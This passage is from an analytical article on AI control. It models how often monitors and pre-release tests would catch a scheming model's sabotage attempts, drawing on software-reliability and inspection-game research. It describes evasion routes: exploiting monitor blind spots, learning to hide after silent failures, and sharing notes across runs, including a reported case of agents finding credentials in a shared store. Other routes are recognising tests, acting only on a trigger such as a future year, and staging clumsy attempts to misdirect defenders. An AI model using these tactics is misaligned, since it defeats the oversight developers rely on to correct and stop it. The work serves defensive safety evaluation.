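Any spread in detection rates around the same average raises the risk, because a lower rate increases the risk more than an equally higher rate reduces it. A moderate spread has little effect. If the two rates were 5% and 15%, the risk would be 20%. Most of the increase to 36% comes from the models that the monitor can't detect at all. The risk would be higher still if those models were also better at sabotage, as they may well be. If the undetectable models had a success rate of 3% and the others 1%, both averages would stay the same and the risk would rise to 41%.

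Improving the monitor where it already works hardly helps. If the company detected every failed attempt by the visible kind, the overall risk would fall only from 36% to 33%. Adding more safeguards also helps little if they all miss the same attempts. Raftari notes that multiplying the reliability of separate layers is valid only if they fail roughly independently, and that several controls offer little extra protection when they depend on the same service or credential.

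The risk depends on whether the blind spot is specific to the model or to the job. If half of all jobs lacked monitoring and the model couldn't identify them, each attempt would have an independent 10% chance of detection, and the risk would still be 17%. If the model could identify them, it would attempt sabotage only on those jobs, and the risk would be 64%.

Records that end at the first decisive event are poor evidence about such patterns. Allignol and colleagues explain that when observers see only whichever of two events comes first, they can't in general work out how the timing of one depends on the timing of the other. A control evaluator is better placed than a medical researcher, because the evaluator knows when the saboteur acts and can run the same saboteur repeatedly. In the example with two kinds of model, an evaluator who saw ten failed, undetected attempts in a row would raise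 the probability that this saboteur is invisible to the monitor from 50% to 91%. A company in a real deployment wouldn't know that the attempts had happened.

### When the model learns from its failures

A silent failure may teach the model something, such as which permission it lacked or which check removed its code. The success and detection rates then change from one attempt to the next. Meir and Gorfine's formula covers this case. For each attempt, it takes the chance that every earlier attempt failed silently, multiplies it by the chance that this one succeeds, and adds up the results:

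P = s₁ + (1 − s₁ − c₁) × s₂ + (1 − s₁ − c₁) × (1 − s₂ − c₂) × s₃ + …

If the success rate starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point after each silent failure, while the detection rate stays at 10%, the chance of success before detection in 50 attempts is 38%. If the success rate instead stays at 2% and the detection rate falls from 10% by one point after each silent failure until it reaches zero, the chance is 39%. Both learning rates are invented, but either one more than doubles the 17% chance when both rates stay fixed. When the model gets better at causing the harm, about 29 of the 38 percentage points come from the first ten attempts. When it learns to hide, only about 13 of the 39 points do, and the rest come from later attempts, which the company can no longer detect.

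To learn in this way, the model needs some record that survives from one job to the next. Starting every job with an empty memory may not prevent this. Raftari describes how OpenAI's agents got round a separation between runs by leaving notes in a shared software store, where agents in other runs found credentials and techniques. When copies can share notes like this, one copy's failure can improve any copy's next attempt, and tests on isolated runs will understate the danger.

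### Does detection end the risk?

All these calculations, including those with a response delay, assume that the company eventually stops the model because it detected an attempt. Redwood Research argues that safety researchers should aim to prevent a scheming model from causing a catastrophe before the company catches it, and should count a catch as a win. A catch gives the company strong evidence that the model is working against it. Even a company that didn't shut the model down could study the attempt and strengthen the safeguards that nearly failed.

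Redwood Research counts an action as caught only if the developer is extremely confident that it was deliberate, which will probably take a large investigation. Many suspicious events won't meet this standard, so c should be lower than the rate at which monitors raise warnings.

How much catching an attempt reduces the risk depends on what changes afterwards. Redwood Research gives the example of safeguards that catch 99% of attempts, while the other 1% succeed. If catching the model changes nothing, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. If each catch halves the model's chance on the next attempt, the total is 2%, and if the first catch ends the deployment, it is 1%. With the weaker safeguards of the running example, the risk is 17% if the company shuts the model down at the first detection. If it kept going instead and each catch halved the model's chance of succeeding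 before the next one, the risk would level off at about 30%. Learning from catches is thus a tolerable substitute for shutdown only when the initial risk is small, and nobody has measured whether a catch would halve the model's chance of success.

Catching an attempt can lower the company's estimate of the total risk, even though it proves that the model is scheming. In another of Redwood Research's illustrations, the company begins with a 25% belief that its model is scheming and a 10% chance that a scheming model would escape, for a total risk of 2.5%. It then catches an attempt, finds that several defences had held independently, and improves them further. The company is now certain that the model is scheming, but the chance of escape has fallen to 2%, so the total risk is 2%. The estimate can rise instead if the investigation shows that the attempt nearly worked. A clever schemer might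 also stage clumsy attempts to draw effort towards the wrong safeguards, and an attempt that was easy to catch is weak evidence that the next serious one will be easy to catch.

The more practical objection is that companies may catch a model and keep using it. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* describes a complete shutdown as rather unlikely. Customers may have contracts that penalise interruptions, and many people inside the company will oppose losing the model. Continuing isn't always irresponsible, since a careful developer might believe it needs the model to reduce the dangers from other companies' AI. The chance of staying safe is then the chance of catching the model before it succeeds when the company has no earlier example to learn from, times the chance when it has one, times the chance when it has two, and so on.

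The author expects the later factors to be better than the first, and guesses that continued deployment would add only one to five times the risk taken before the first catch. That might be acceptable if the initial risk was 1%. If it was 17%, the total risk would be about a third at the low end of the range, and harm would be almost certain at the high end.

The formula can account for a company's reluctance to stop a model it has caught. If the company has a 50% chance of stopping the model after each catch and otherwise changes nothing, the effective detection rate is 5%, and the risk over 50 attempts is 28%. If there is instead an even chance that the company always stops the model or never does, the risk is the average of 17% and 64%, or 40%. Reluctance that persists from one catch to the next raises the risk in the same way as a blind spot in the monitor.

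*Catching AIs red-handed*, from Redwood Research, proposes a minimum response to the first evidence that a model in use is scheming. The company would disclose the evidence publicly and stop almost all use of that model and any other that is about as capable or more so. It would resume using them only if independent AI safety experts judged that this was its best way to reduce risk. The author doubts that a company willing to deploy known schemers would act this responsibly, and therefore recommends that developers commit to a shutdown in advance and reserve the right in their customer contracts to suspend a model that has tried to escape.

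## How rare can sabotage be and still show up in tests before release?

Before releasing a model, a company can give it many test tasks and check whether it attempts sabotage in any of them. But a schemer might attempt sabotage on only one task in ten thousand, so a few hundred clean tests would be almost no evidence that the model isn't a schemer. How much a clean result rules out depends on the number of tests, and is easy to calculate if the tests are good.

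Let p be the model's attempt rate, the share of tasks on which it attempts sabotage. Assume for now that the tests are a random sample of the tasks the model will do in real use, that the model treats test tasks the same way as real ones, that evaluators recognise every attempt, and that attempts on different tasks are independent.

### The rule of three

A model with attempt rate p makes no attempt in n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Evaluators usually look for the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

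(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n tests with no attempts, the 95% upper bound on the attempt rate is about 3/n.

For 2,100 clean tests, the bound is about 0.14%, or about 1,430 attempts in a million tasks. If each task takes an hour, a hundred copies of the model running continuously would finish a million tasks in about fourteen months. A model that attempts sabotage on one task in 10,000 would have an 81% chance of passing all 2,100 tests, and would then make about 100 attempts in the million tasks. Evaluators would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it make at least one attempt.

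The 95% means that any rate above the bound would have produced at least one attempt in at least 95% of such experiments. It is not the probability that this model's rate is below the bound. To get a probability for this model, the company has to start from what it believed before the tests. If it thought there was a 10% chance that the model was a schemer with a rate of one in 10,000 and a 90% chance that it was harmless, 2,100 clean tests should lower the 10% only to 8.3%, and 30,000 should lower it to about 0.6%.

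Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did a similar calculation for an observer who starts with no knowledge of how often a program fails. After any period without a failure, this observer should see a 50:50 chance of going at least as long again without one. By that reasoning, 2,100 clean tests give even odds of no attempt in the next 2,100 tasks, but only a 0.2% chance of none in the next million. This is too pessimistic for an AI model, because it gives no weight to the possibility that the model never attempts sabotage. But a company needs evidence other than the tests to justify more optimism. Littlewood and Strigini likewise argue that somebody who tests a program for only a thousandth of the failure-free time they require must essentially have believed in its reliability beforehand.

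### A bound that holds for any attempt rate

A schemer that attempts sabotage often enough to do a lot of damage after release would probably fail the tests, and if it lowered its rate enough to probably pass, it would make few attempts after release. This limits how many attempts it can expect to make, whatever rate it adopts.

Say the company releases the model only if all n tests are clean, and the model then does N tasks. Counting a model that fails the tests as making no attempts in use, the expected number of attempts is

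N × p × (1 − p)^n

To find the worst rate, set the derivative with respect to p to zero. This gives 1 − p = n × p, or p = 1/(n + 1). Putting that rate back into the formula gives

(N/n) × (1 − 1/(n + 1))^(n + 1)

The second factor rises towards 1/e, about 0.37, as n grows, but never reaches it, so the expected number of attempts is always below N/(e·n). With 2,100 tests and a million later tasks, this upper bound is about 175 attempts.

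| Attempt rate | Chance of passing 2,100 tests | Expected attempts in a million tasks after passing | Chance of passing × expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | less than 1 in a billion | 10,000 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12% | 1,000 | 122 |
| 1 in 2,101 (the worst rate) | 37% | 476 | 175 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 81% | 100 | 81 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 10 | 9.8 |

The figure of 175 applies before testing, when the model might still fail and not be released. If a model with the worst rate passes, the company should expect 476 attempts from it.

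The derivation comes from research on software faults. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, showed that the chance of a fault staying hidden through T tests and causing a failure on the next run is below 1/(eT), no matter how often the fault causes failures. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, had already derived the equivalent limit for continuous time. They added up the limits for all the faults in a program, so the N in their formula is the number of faults, not the number of later tasks.

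The limits also add up when a company retrains a model after it fails and then tests the new version. Each version gets its own chance to pass undetected, so a company willing to try five versions has a limit of about 876 attempts instead of 175.

### From attempts to successes

If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time, 175 attempts mean an expected 3.5 successes. To bring that down to 0.05, which also keeps the chance of any success below 5%, the company would need

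n = 1,000,000 × 0.02 / (e × 0.05) ≈ 147,000 tests

The rule of three would require about eight times as many, 1.2 million, because it is stricter. It requires 95% confidence that a model that has passed has a low enough rate to meet the same limit.

If a single success causes the full harm, the expected number of successes overstates the danger, because later successes add nothing. With 2,100 tests and no monitoring after release, a schemer's chance of passing the tests and then succeeding at least once is at most 71%. If the company also detects 10% of attempts and stops the model at the first detection, the maximum drops to 15%, only slightly below the 17% for monitoring without tests. The tests help so little because a monitored schemer needs only a few dozen attempts, and a model that makes 34 attempts in a million tasks passes 2,100 tests 93% of the time. With 147,000 tests and the same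 monitoring, the maximum falls to 3.6%.

The 2% success rate has to come from a separate experiment, usually one in which testers tell the model to attempt sabotage. If a patient schemer's attempts succeeded 20% of the time, the company would need 1.5 million tests to reach the same limit of 0.05.

### When the tests differ from real use

Littlewood and Strigini warn that test results predict a program's reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use, and that the same program can be much less reliable at one site than at another. Bishop calculated the effect of a mismatch between testing and use for a program with two branches of equal length. Testers send 99% of runs down one branch, but in real use the runs split evenly. The other branch then runs fifty times as often as it did in testing, and the limit on failures, averaged over the places where a fault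 might be, rises about 17-fold.

A schemer that sabotages only one kind of job creates a larger gap. If it targets only jobs involving cloud accounts, and these make up 1% of the tests but half of real use, just 21 of the 2,100 tests could reveal sabotage. The limit on its attempts then rises from 175 to about 8,800.

Bishop found that, assuming every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault, testers can sometimes protect themselves against changes in use by testing each branch in proportion to the amount of code in it. He doubts that real programs allow this exactly. An evaluator could likewise give more tests to the jobs where sabotage is most likely, but would have to guess which those are. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* offers a way to estimate the confidence bound when tests and use differ.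 To apply such a correction, evaluators would need to know the mix of tasks in real use, which a company may not know before release.

A software fault behaves the same way whether or not anybody is testing the program, but a model that recognises a test can choose to behave well. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, argues that even a very perceptive scheming model would probably make an occasional mistake. But if the model mistook one test in a hundred for real work, 2,100 tests would provide only as much evidence as 21, and the upper limit on its sabotage attempts would be about 17,500. If it never made that mistake, no number of clean tests would set an upper limit.

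### When evaluators miss an attempt

If evaluators recognise only half of the attempts in their tests, the limit doubles to 350. Bishop and Bloomfield describe the same effect in software. If programmers need to see a fault cause several failures before they can identify and correct it, the limit is multiplied by the number of failures they need to see.

Recognizing sabotage may be harder than producing the tests. The Alignment Research Center's proposal assumes a "catastrophe detector" that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophic action and that a useful and harmless model would almost never set off. The center says it doesn't know how to build one. Even a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce 147 alarms in 147,000 tests of an honest model. Investigators could easily dismiss a real attempt among that many false alarms.

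A confirmed attempt, however, would be very strong evidence. The Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a harmless model to take by accident, so even a rough estimate of how often they occur can separate a schemer from a harmless model. One unmistakable attempt in 2,100 tests would outweigh the other 2,099 clean results. The argument is weaker for lesser harms, because an honest model can easily write a faulty check that looks deliberately weakened.

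### How targeted tests help

Evaluators can get more from their tests by choosing situations that give a schemer more reason to act, such as a job with access to the model's own weights. If the schemer attempts sabotage g times as often in these tests as in ordinary use, each targeted test counts as g ordinary ones, and the limit becomes N/(e·g·n). If g is 70, the 2,100 tests would count as 147,000 ordinary ones.

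Tests are more likely to catch rare sabotage if they focus on the jobs where the model attempts it. Suppose 1% of real jobs give access to the weights, and the model attempts sabotage only on 1% of those. Its overall rate is one in 10,000, so 2,100 randomly chosen tests would miss it 81% of the time. If all 2,100 tests gave access to the weights, the chance of missing it would be less than one in a billion. A clean result would put an upper bound of 0.14% on the sabotage rate for those jobs, or about 14 such attempts per million jobs of all kinds, but it would leave the other 99% of jobs untested.

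Statisticians call this importance sampling. They draw the important cases more often than they occur in reality, then scale the result back down. To scale it correctly, they need to know how common those cases are.

Many targeted tests have no such link to real use, because the evaluators invent scenarios that the model would never meet in its ordinary work. To measure g directly, they would have to compare the attempt rate in these scenarios with the rate on ordinary tasks. If neither set of tests finds an attempt, the comparison can't give them an estimate of g. And if the ordinary rate is one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 ordinary tests to have a good chance of seeing one attempt, and they were using targeted tests to avoid running that many.

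They could instead estimate g with a stand-in model trained to misbehave, but a real schemer may want different things. It may also suspect a trap when an opportunity looks too good, in which case g could be below 1. As with detection rates, an average can hide a blind spot. If half of all possible schemers were 140 times as likely to act in the targeted tests and the other half never acted in them, the average g would be 70, yet a clean result would place no limit on the second half.

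Littlewood and Strigini took a similar view of stress testing, in which engineers run software under unusually demanding conditions. They thought it was much better for finding faults than for measuring dependability, because nobody can define stress well enough for software. Targeted tests are probably the best way to find a schemer, but if they find nothing, evaluators have no good basis for claiming that 2,100 tests were worth 147,000.

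The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophic action without having to observe an attempt. It treats a red team (people who try to provoke bad behaviour) as a random process that produces inputs, and asks how likely that process is to produce one that triggers such an action. When the probability is very small, even billions of samples may contain no example, so the Center wants to estimate it from the model's internal workings. In its illustration, a catastrophic action requires twenty features inside the network to be active at once. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, the probability is one in 10^40. A model deliberately planning a catastrophe would presumably activate many of them together, so the estimate could not assume independence. When the Center described the idea, its methods had not beaten importance sampling in its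 experiments.

### What engineers learned from software that must almost never fail

Aviation faced the same statistical problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. That is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to demonstrate similar reliability by testing. If the software had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

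AI companies have an advantage because they can run many copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli say that testers of fault-tolerant systems can rarely afford more than ten copies, whereas a hundred copies of an AI model could finish 147,000 hour-long tests in about two months. Judging the results would take longer. If a person spent ten minutes on each test, the work would take 24,500 hours, or about twelve years for one full-time reviewer. Butler and Finelli noticed a similar problem with software, where checking the answers often makes a test take longer than the program's normal run. An AI reviewer would be much faster, but the company would need to know how often it misses sabotage.

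Correcting each fault as it turns up brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so those that remain cause failures more and more rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A company that retrains its model whenever a test exposes sabotage should expect to remove the frequent kinds first too. It would also have to test the new version from the beginning, because a correction can introduce a new fault, and retraining might teach a scheming model which attempts the evaluators notice.

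Some engineers hoped to avoid the long tests by having separate teams write versions of a program and using the majority's output. If three versions each failed independently once in a million runs, two would fail together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli objected that confirming this independence would take tests as long as those the method was supposed to replace. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. The same objection applies if an AI company multiplies a small chance that training produced a schemer by a small chance that the tests would miss one. The two chances may not be independent, because the training that produced the schemer may also have taught it to recognise tests.

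Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the wider system so that its safety doesn't depend on nearly perfect software. They cite British guidelines for nuclear plants, under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. Separate safety mechanisms must provide any further reliability the plant needs. An AI company could likewise limit how much it relies on clean test results, and require access controls and monitoring to cover the remaining risk.

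### Inspecting somebody who wants to cheat

Arms inspectors, unlike software testers, have to expect deliberate concealment. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers inspectors who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, while the other side may tamper with whatever they sample from. It helped found inspection games, a branch of game theory in which an inspector and a possible violator each choose a strategy. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents this branch as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, with uses in arms control, auditing and environmental surveillance.

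*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes and extends Dresher's game. In a basic version, the inspector has fewer inspections than time periods, and the violator can count the inspector's visits. In an example with two periods and one inspection, the violator gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 from a detected one. The violator waits for the second period if the inspector always comes in the first, and acts at once if the inspector never does.

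The inspector therefore has to be unpredictable. Let q be the chance of an inspection in the first period. A violator who acts at once gains 1 − 2q on average. A violator who waits can act safely only if the inspector has already come, and so gains q on average. The inspector does best by making these two gains equal, which gives q = 1/3. The violator can then gain no more than 1/3 on average.

If a company does all its testing before release, a model that can tell when the tests are over only has to behave until then. If the model can't tell tests from real work, the timing doesn't affect the chance of catching it. For example, a scheming model that makes 50 attempts per million tasks has a 10% chance of making at least one in 2,100 tests before release, and the company has the same chance of examining at least one attempt if it instead inspects 2,100 randomly chosen tasks during use. Tests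 before release come before any harm, but random inspections would also work against a model that recognises tests, provided it can't predict which tasks the company will inspect.

Von Stengel's extension allows for repeated violations, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the largest reward comes when the thief has enough for a bomb. The game ends when the inspector catches a violation. Under his assumptions, the best inspection schedule depends only on how many periods and inspections remain, not on how many violations have already succeeded. An inspector can therefore follow it without knowing about earlier violations, which a company usually wouldn't know about. But he assumes that an inspection always exposes a violation in progress, and that the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake. If a model's first success completes the harm, any penalty the company could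 impose might do little to deter it.

Inspectors can also gain by announcing their strategy in advance, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. In von Stengel's game, an inspector who commits to the random schedule can deter all violations while inspections remain. A company that wanted this effect would have to keep inspecting throughout the deployment, since a schemer that knew the last inspection was over would have no reason to behave.

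## Can a small test forecast failures at the scale of real use?

By the rule of three, a thousand clean tests only rule out attempt rates above about 0.3%. That calculation uses only whether the model misbehaved on each test. If one model had a 3% chance of sabotaging a test task and another had a one-in-a-billion chance, both would probably pass. An evaluator who knew these probabilities would see that the first model came much closer to failing, and could use such near misses to estimate what will happen over many more tasks.

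Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, developed a forecast of this kind in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. It starts from each input's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single response to that input shows the unwanted behaviour. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request may get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer the next time.

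An evaluator can estimate this probability by running the same input many times and counting how often the behaviour occurs. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, the evaluator can instead multiply the probabilities the model gives to each successive word. This takes only one pass through the model, but it leaves out other wordings of the same answer.

A model's attempt rate is the average, over all the tasks it does, of its elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given task leads it to attempt sabotage. A model with an average of one in 10,000 could have that same chance on every task, or it could always attempt sabotage on one task in 10,000 and never on the rest. Running a single task many times can expose the first kind of model, but it exposes the second only if the evaluator happens to have a task that triggers sabotage.

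### From ten scores to a forecast

The method has four steps. All logarithms are natural.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every input in the test.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 inputs, about one input in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest. These fractions are called survival probabilities. Fit a straight line to the ten points: log(survival probability) = a × score + b.
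4. Extend the line. Among n inputs, the highest score should be close to the one that a single input in n reaches. Setting the survival probability to 1/n gives −log n = a × Q(n) + b, and so

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Here Q(n) is the forecast score, and exp(−exp(−Q(n))) turns it back into a probability.

The equation in the original paper has the wrong sign in front of b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct version.

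Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, the highest elicitation probability is 3.6%, the tenth-highest is 0.7%, and the eight in between lie on the line through those two points. That line has a = −5.75 and b = −13.8.

| Number of inputs | −log p for the worst input | Score | Elicitation probability of the worst input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.96 | −1.60 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.32 | −1.20 | 3.6% |
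| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.23 | −0.80 | 11% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.49 | −0.40 | 22% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs adds 0.4 to the score, which is the same as multiplying −log p by 0.67. With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 10,000 inputs would be 98% instead of 11%.

Inputs other than the worst one also add to the danger. If the line holds and the model does each of the 100,000 tasks once, the riskiest 1,000 will produce about 19 failures in total. In the original test, running every task once would produce an average of only about 0.2 failures from the riskiest ten, so an evaluator could easily have seen none. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the chance of at least one failure could be high even when no single input was likely to cause one.

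Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent values follows one of three distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the survival probability falls in a straight line at high values. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores belong to this type, and support the choice with an analogy to how regularly language models improve with more training. The analogy is suggestive but doesn't prove the assumption, so the case for the method rests mainly on how well it forecasts.

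### How accurate were the forecasts?

In the main tests, the unwanted behaviour was giving out dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests on each topic, used 100 to 1,000 of them as the test, and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their forecasts with those of a simpler baseline, the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

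Of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were within that range.

| What they forecast | Measure | Line through top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst request for dangerous information | Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst request for dangerous information | Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
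| Share of requests above a risk threshold | Average error, in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a deployment | Average error, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst instructions in multiple-choice tests | Average error, in percentage points | 5 | 12 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. A company couldn't use an estimate that far off to tell a 1% risk from a 50% risk, but many of the probabilities in these tests were tiny because the tests measured the chance of one exact sentence. Increasing the test size from 100 requests to 1,000 cut the typical error to about a fifth of its size.

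In a smaller experiment that came closer to what a company needs to know, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers to 10,000 requests and searched them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. They then looked at cases where no request in the test had reached an elicitation probability of 50% but one in the later set did. The forecast gave advance warning in 75% of those cases.

The multiple-choice tests are the nearest to sabotage. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, and asked the model questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and copying itself or important information elsewhere. One question asked whether it would resist a temporary shutdown. They forecast the probability that the model would pick the misaligned answer under the worst system prompt. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*,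 Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the average error was 2.5 times lower than the baseline's. The advantage was smaller on the questions for which a forecast matters most, where no prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%. On those questions, the error was 14 percentage points for the forecast and 18 for the baseline. A schemer would also have good reason to choose the harmless answer to such questions, whatever it intended to do.

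The experiments used only models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind two of them), so the error rates may not carry over to current models. The largest gap between test and deployment was about a thousandfold, because checking forecasts across a larger gap would have been too expensive. A company that tests 1,000 inputs and expects a billion would be forecasting across a millionfold gap, which is twice as far on a logarithmic scale. The test inputs also always came from the same source as the deployment inputs.

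### When the line is wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum found that one source of error is how the method assigns a rarity to each score. It assumes that one input in 1,000 reaches the highest of 1,000 scores. The top score's true rarity varies from sample to sample and averages about one in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. The tenth-highest score averages one in 105, close to the one in 100 that the method assumes. The ten highest scores therefore span a wider range of rarities than the method assumes, which makes its line too steep and its forecast too high on average.

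This agrees with Jones and colleagues' finding that only about a third of their misuse forecasts were too low. A different formula for the rarities would remove the bias, but not the random scatter of a forecast based on ten points. Schwarzer and Niekum advise against relying on the bias as a safety margin, because its size depends on the number of points, the length of the forecast and the shape of the tail.

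The tail may also curve, which would make the forecast too high if scores rise more slowly than the line among rarer inputs and too low if they rise faster.

The most dangerous error occurs when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test happened to miss. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a small model had to keep a password secret. Most of their prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract it, but 0.32% were much stronger attacks optimised against that model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of the strong attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The ten highest test scores then came only from moderate attacks, so the forecast based on them was far too low.

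They designed that case to make the method fail, but the method also failed on real conversations. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low. So although the method tends to overestimate risk, it can't be relied on to do so, even when the forecast covers only about eight times as many prompts as the test.

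Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and train the model until the line fitted to the test results predicts the deployment results. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training. But a model can become easier to forecast and less safe at the same time. When they left out a rule that stops training from raising the risk scores, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from 11% to over 50%.

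The remedy would be hard to apply to sabotage because training requires examples of the rare inputs that the model handles badly. A company that knew which situations would prompt its model to attempt sabotage could simply test the model in them.

### A model that waits for the right moment

A schemer that acts only under particular conditions is a clear example of a missing group. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Alignment Research Center's work, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that checks every input for signs of the current year. The model behaves exactly as its developers want until it believes the year is 2032, then does something completely different.

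Suppose the condition holds on one task in 100,000, and the model then attempts sabotage 90% of the time. On every other task it is honest, and its highest elicitation probability is one in a trillion among 100 tasks and one in ten billion among 1,000. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of containing no task that meets the condition. In that case, the forecast risk for the worst of a million tasks would be about one in 600,000. A million tasks would actually include about ten that meet the condition, and the model would attempt sabotage on nine of them.

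The 1,000 honest tasks contain no information about what the model does when the condition holds, so measuring them more carefully or fitting a better curve wouldn't help. Schwarzer and Niekum make the same point more generally. If scores on common inputs give little information about scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can predict the scores on the rare ones.

Whether a small test can forecast failures depends partly on whether the model's behaviour changes abruptly or gradually. A model that was unsure whether its condition held might act on a small fraction of the doubtful cases. Those tasks would have raised elicitation probabilities and would be more common than tasks that clearly met the condition, so a line through the highest scores might pick up the trend. A model that waited until it was nearly certain would give no such warning. A model that recognised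 the tests wouldn't either, because all of its measured probabilities would describe its behaviour under observation. Jones and colleagues' experiments can't show which pattern to expect, because nobody had reason to think that the models in them were waiting for a condition to be met.

They do suggest continuing the measurements during deployment, by tracking the highest elicitation probability on real inputs and updating the forecast. That would account for some of the mismatch between tests and use. It would help least with an abrupt change, because the first input with a high elicitation probability might also trigger the first attempt.

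### Finding rare outputs with fewer samples

The forecast needs good estimates of elicitation probabilities, and direct sampling takes many samples when they are small. If the probability is one in 10,000, a set of 500 samples has only a 5% chance of including even one example of the behavior. Several methods published in 2026 need fewer samples.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing one answer per request can miss harmful responses that appear with repeated sampling. The study gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. For the most resistant of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

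They then used importance sampling, the same technique of oversampling and scaling back that evaluators can apply to test tasks, but applied it to the model's answers. The first step is to make a less safe version of the model. They compare its internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, take the average difference, and add that difference back in while the model is writing. The altered model gives harmful answers much more often. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

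estimate = (1/k) × sum over the harmful answers of (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model)

where k is the total number of answers sampled. Say the original model would write a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one does so once in ten, with every harmful answer equally affected. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as one thousandth of an answer, and 50 × 0.001/500 gives back one in 10,000.

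The altered model must not differ too much from the original. If it writes harmful answers that the original would almost never write, those answers will get weights close to zero, and the estimate will depend on a few samples. Angell and colleagues therefore tune the strength of the alteration, blend the two models' word choices, and switch to the original model after the first part of an answer. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

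They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can change an elicitation probability by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the model Phi-4 had a probability of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer, and the worst of 25 rewordings raised it to 19%. An accurate estimate for one input is therefore a poor guide to the risk from similarly worded inputs. Angell and colleagues addressed this by combining estimates from many inputs. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, they accurately predicted the worst risk among the other 70%. This was an easy test of forecasting, since the second group was little more than twice as large as the first, and a random split would put rewordings of the same request in both.

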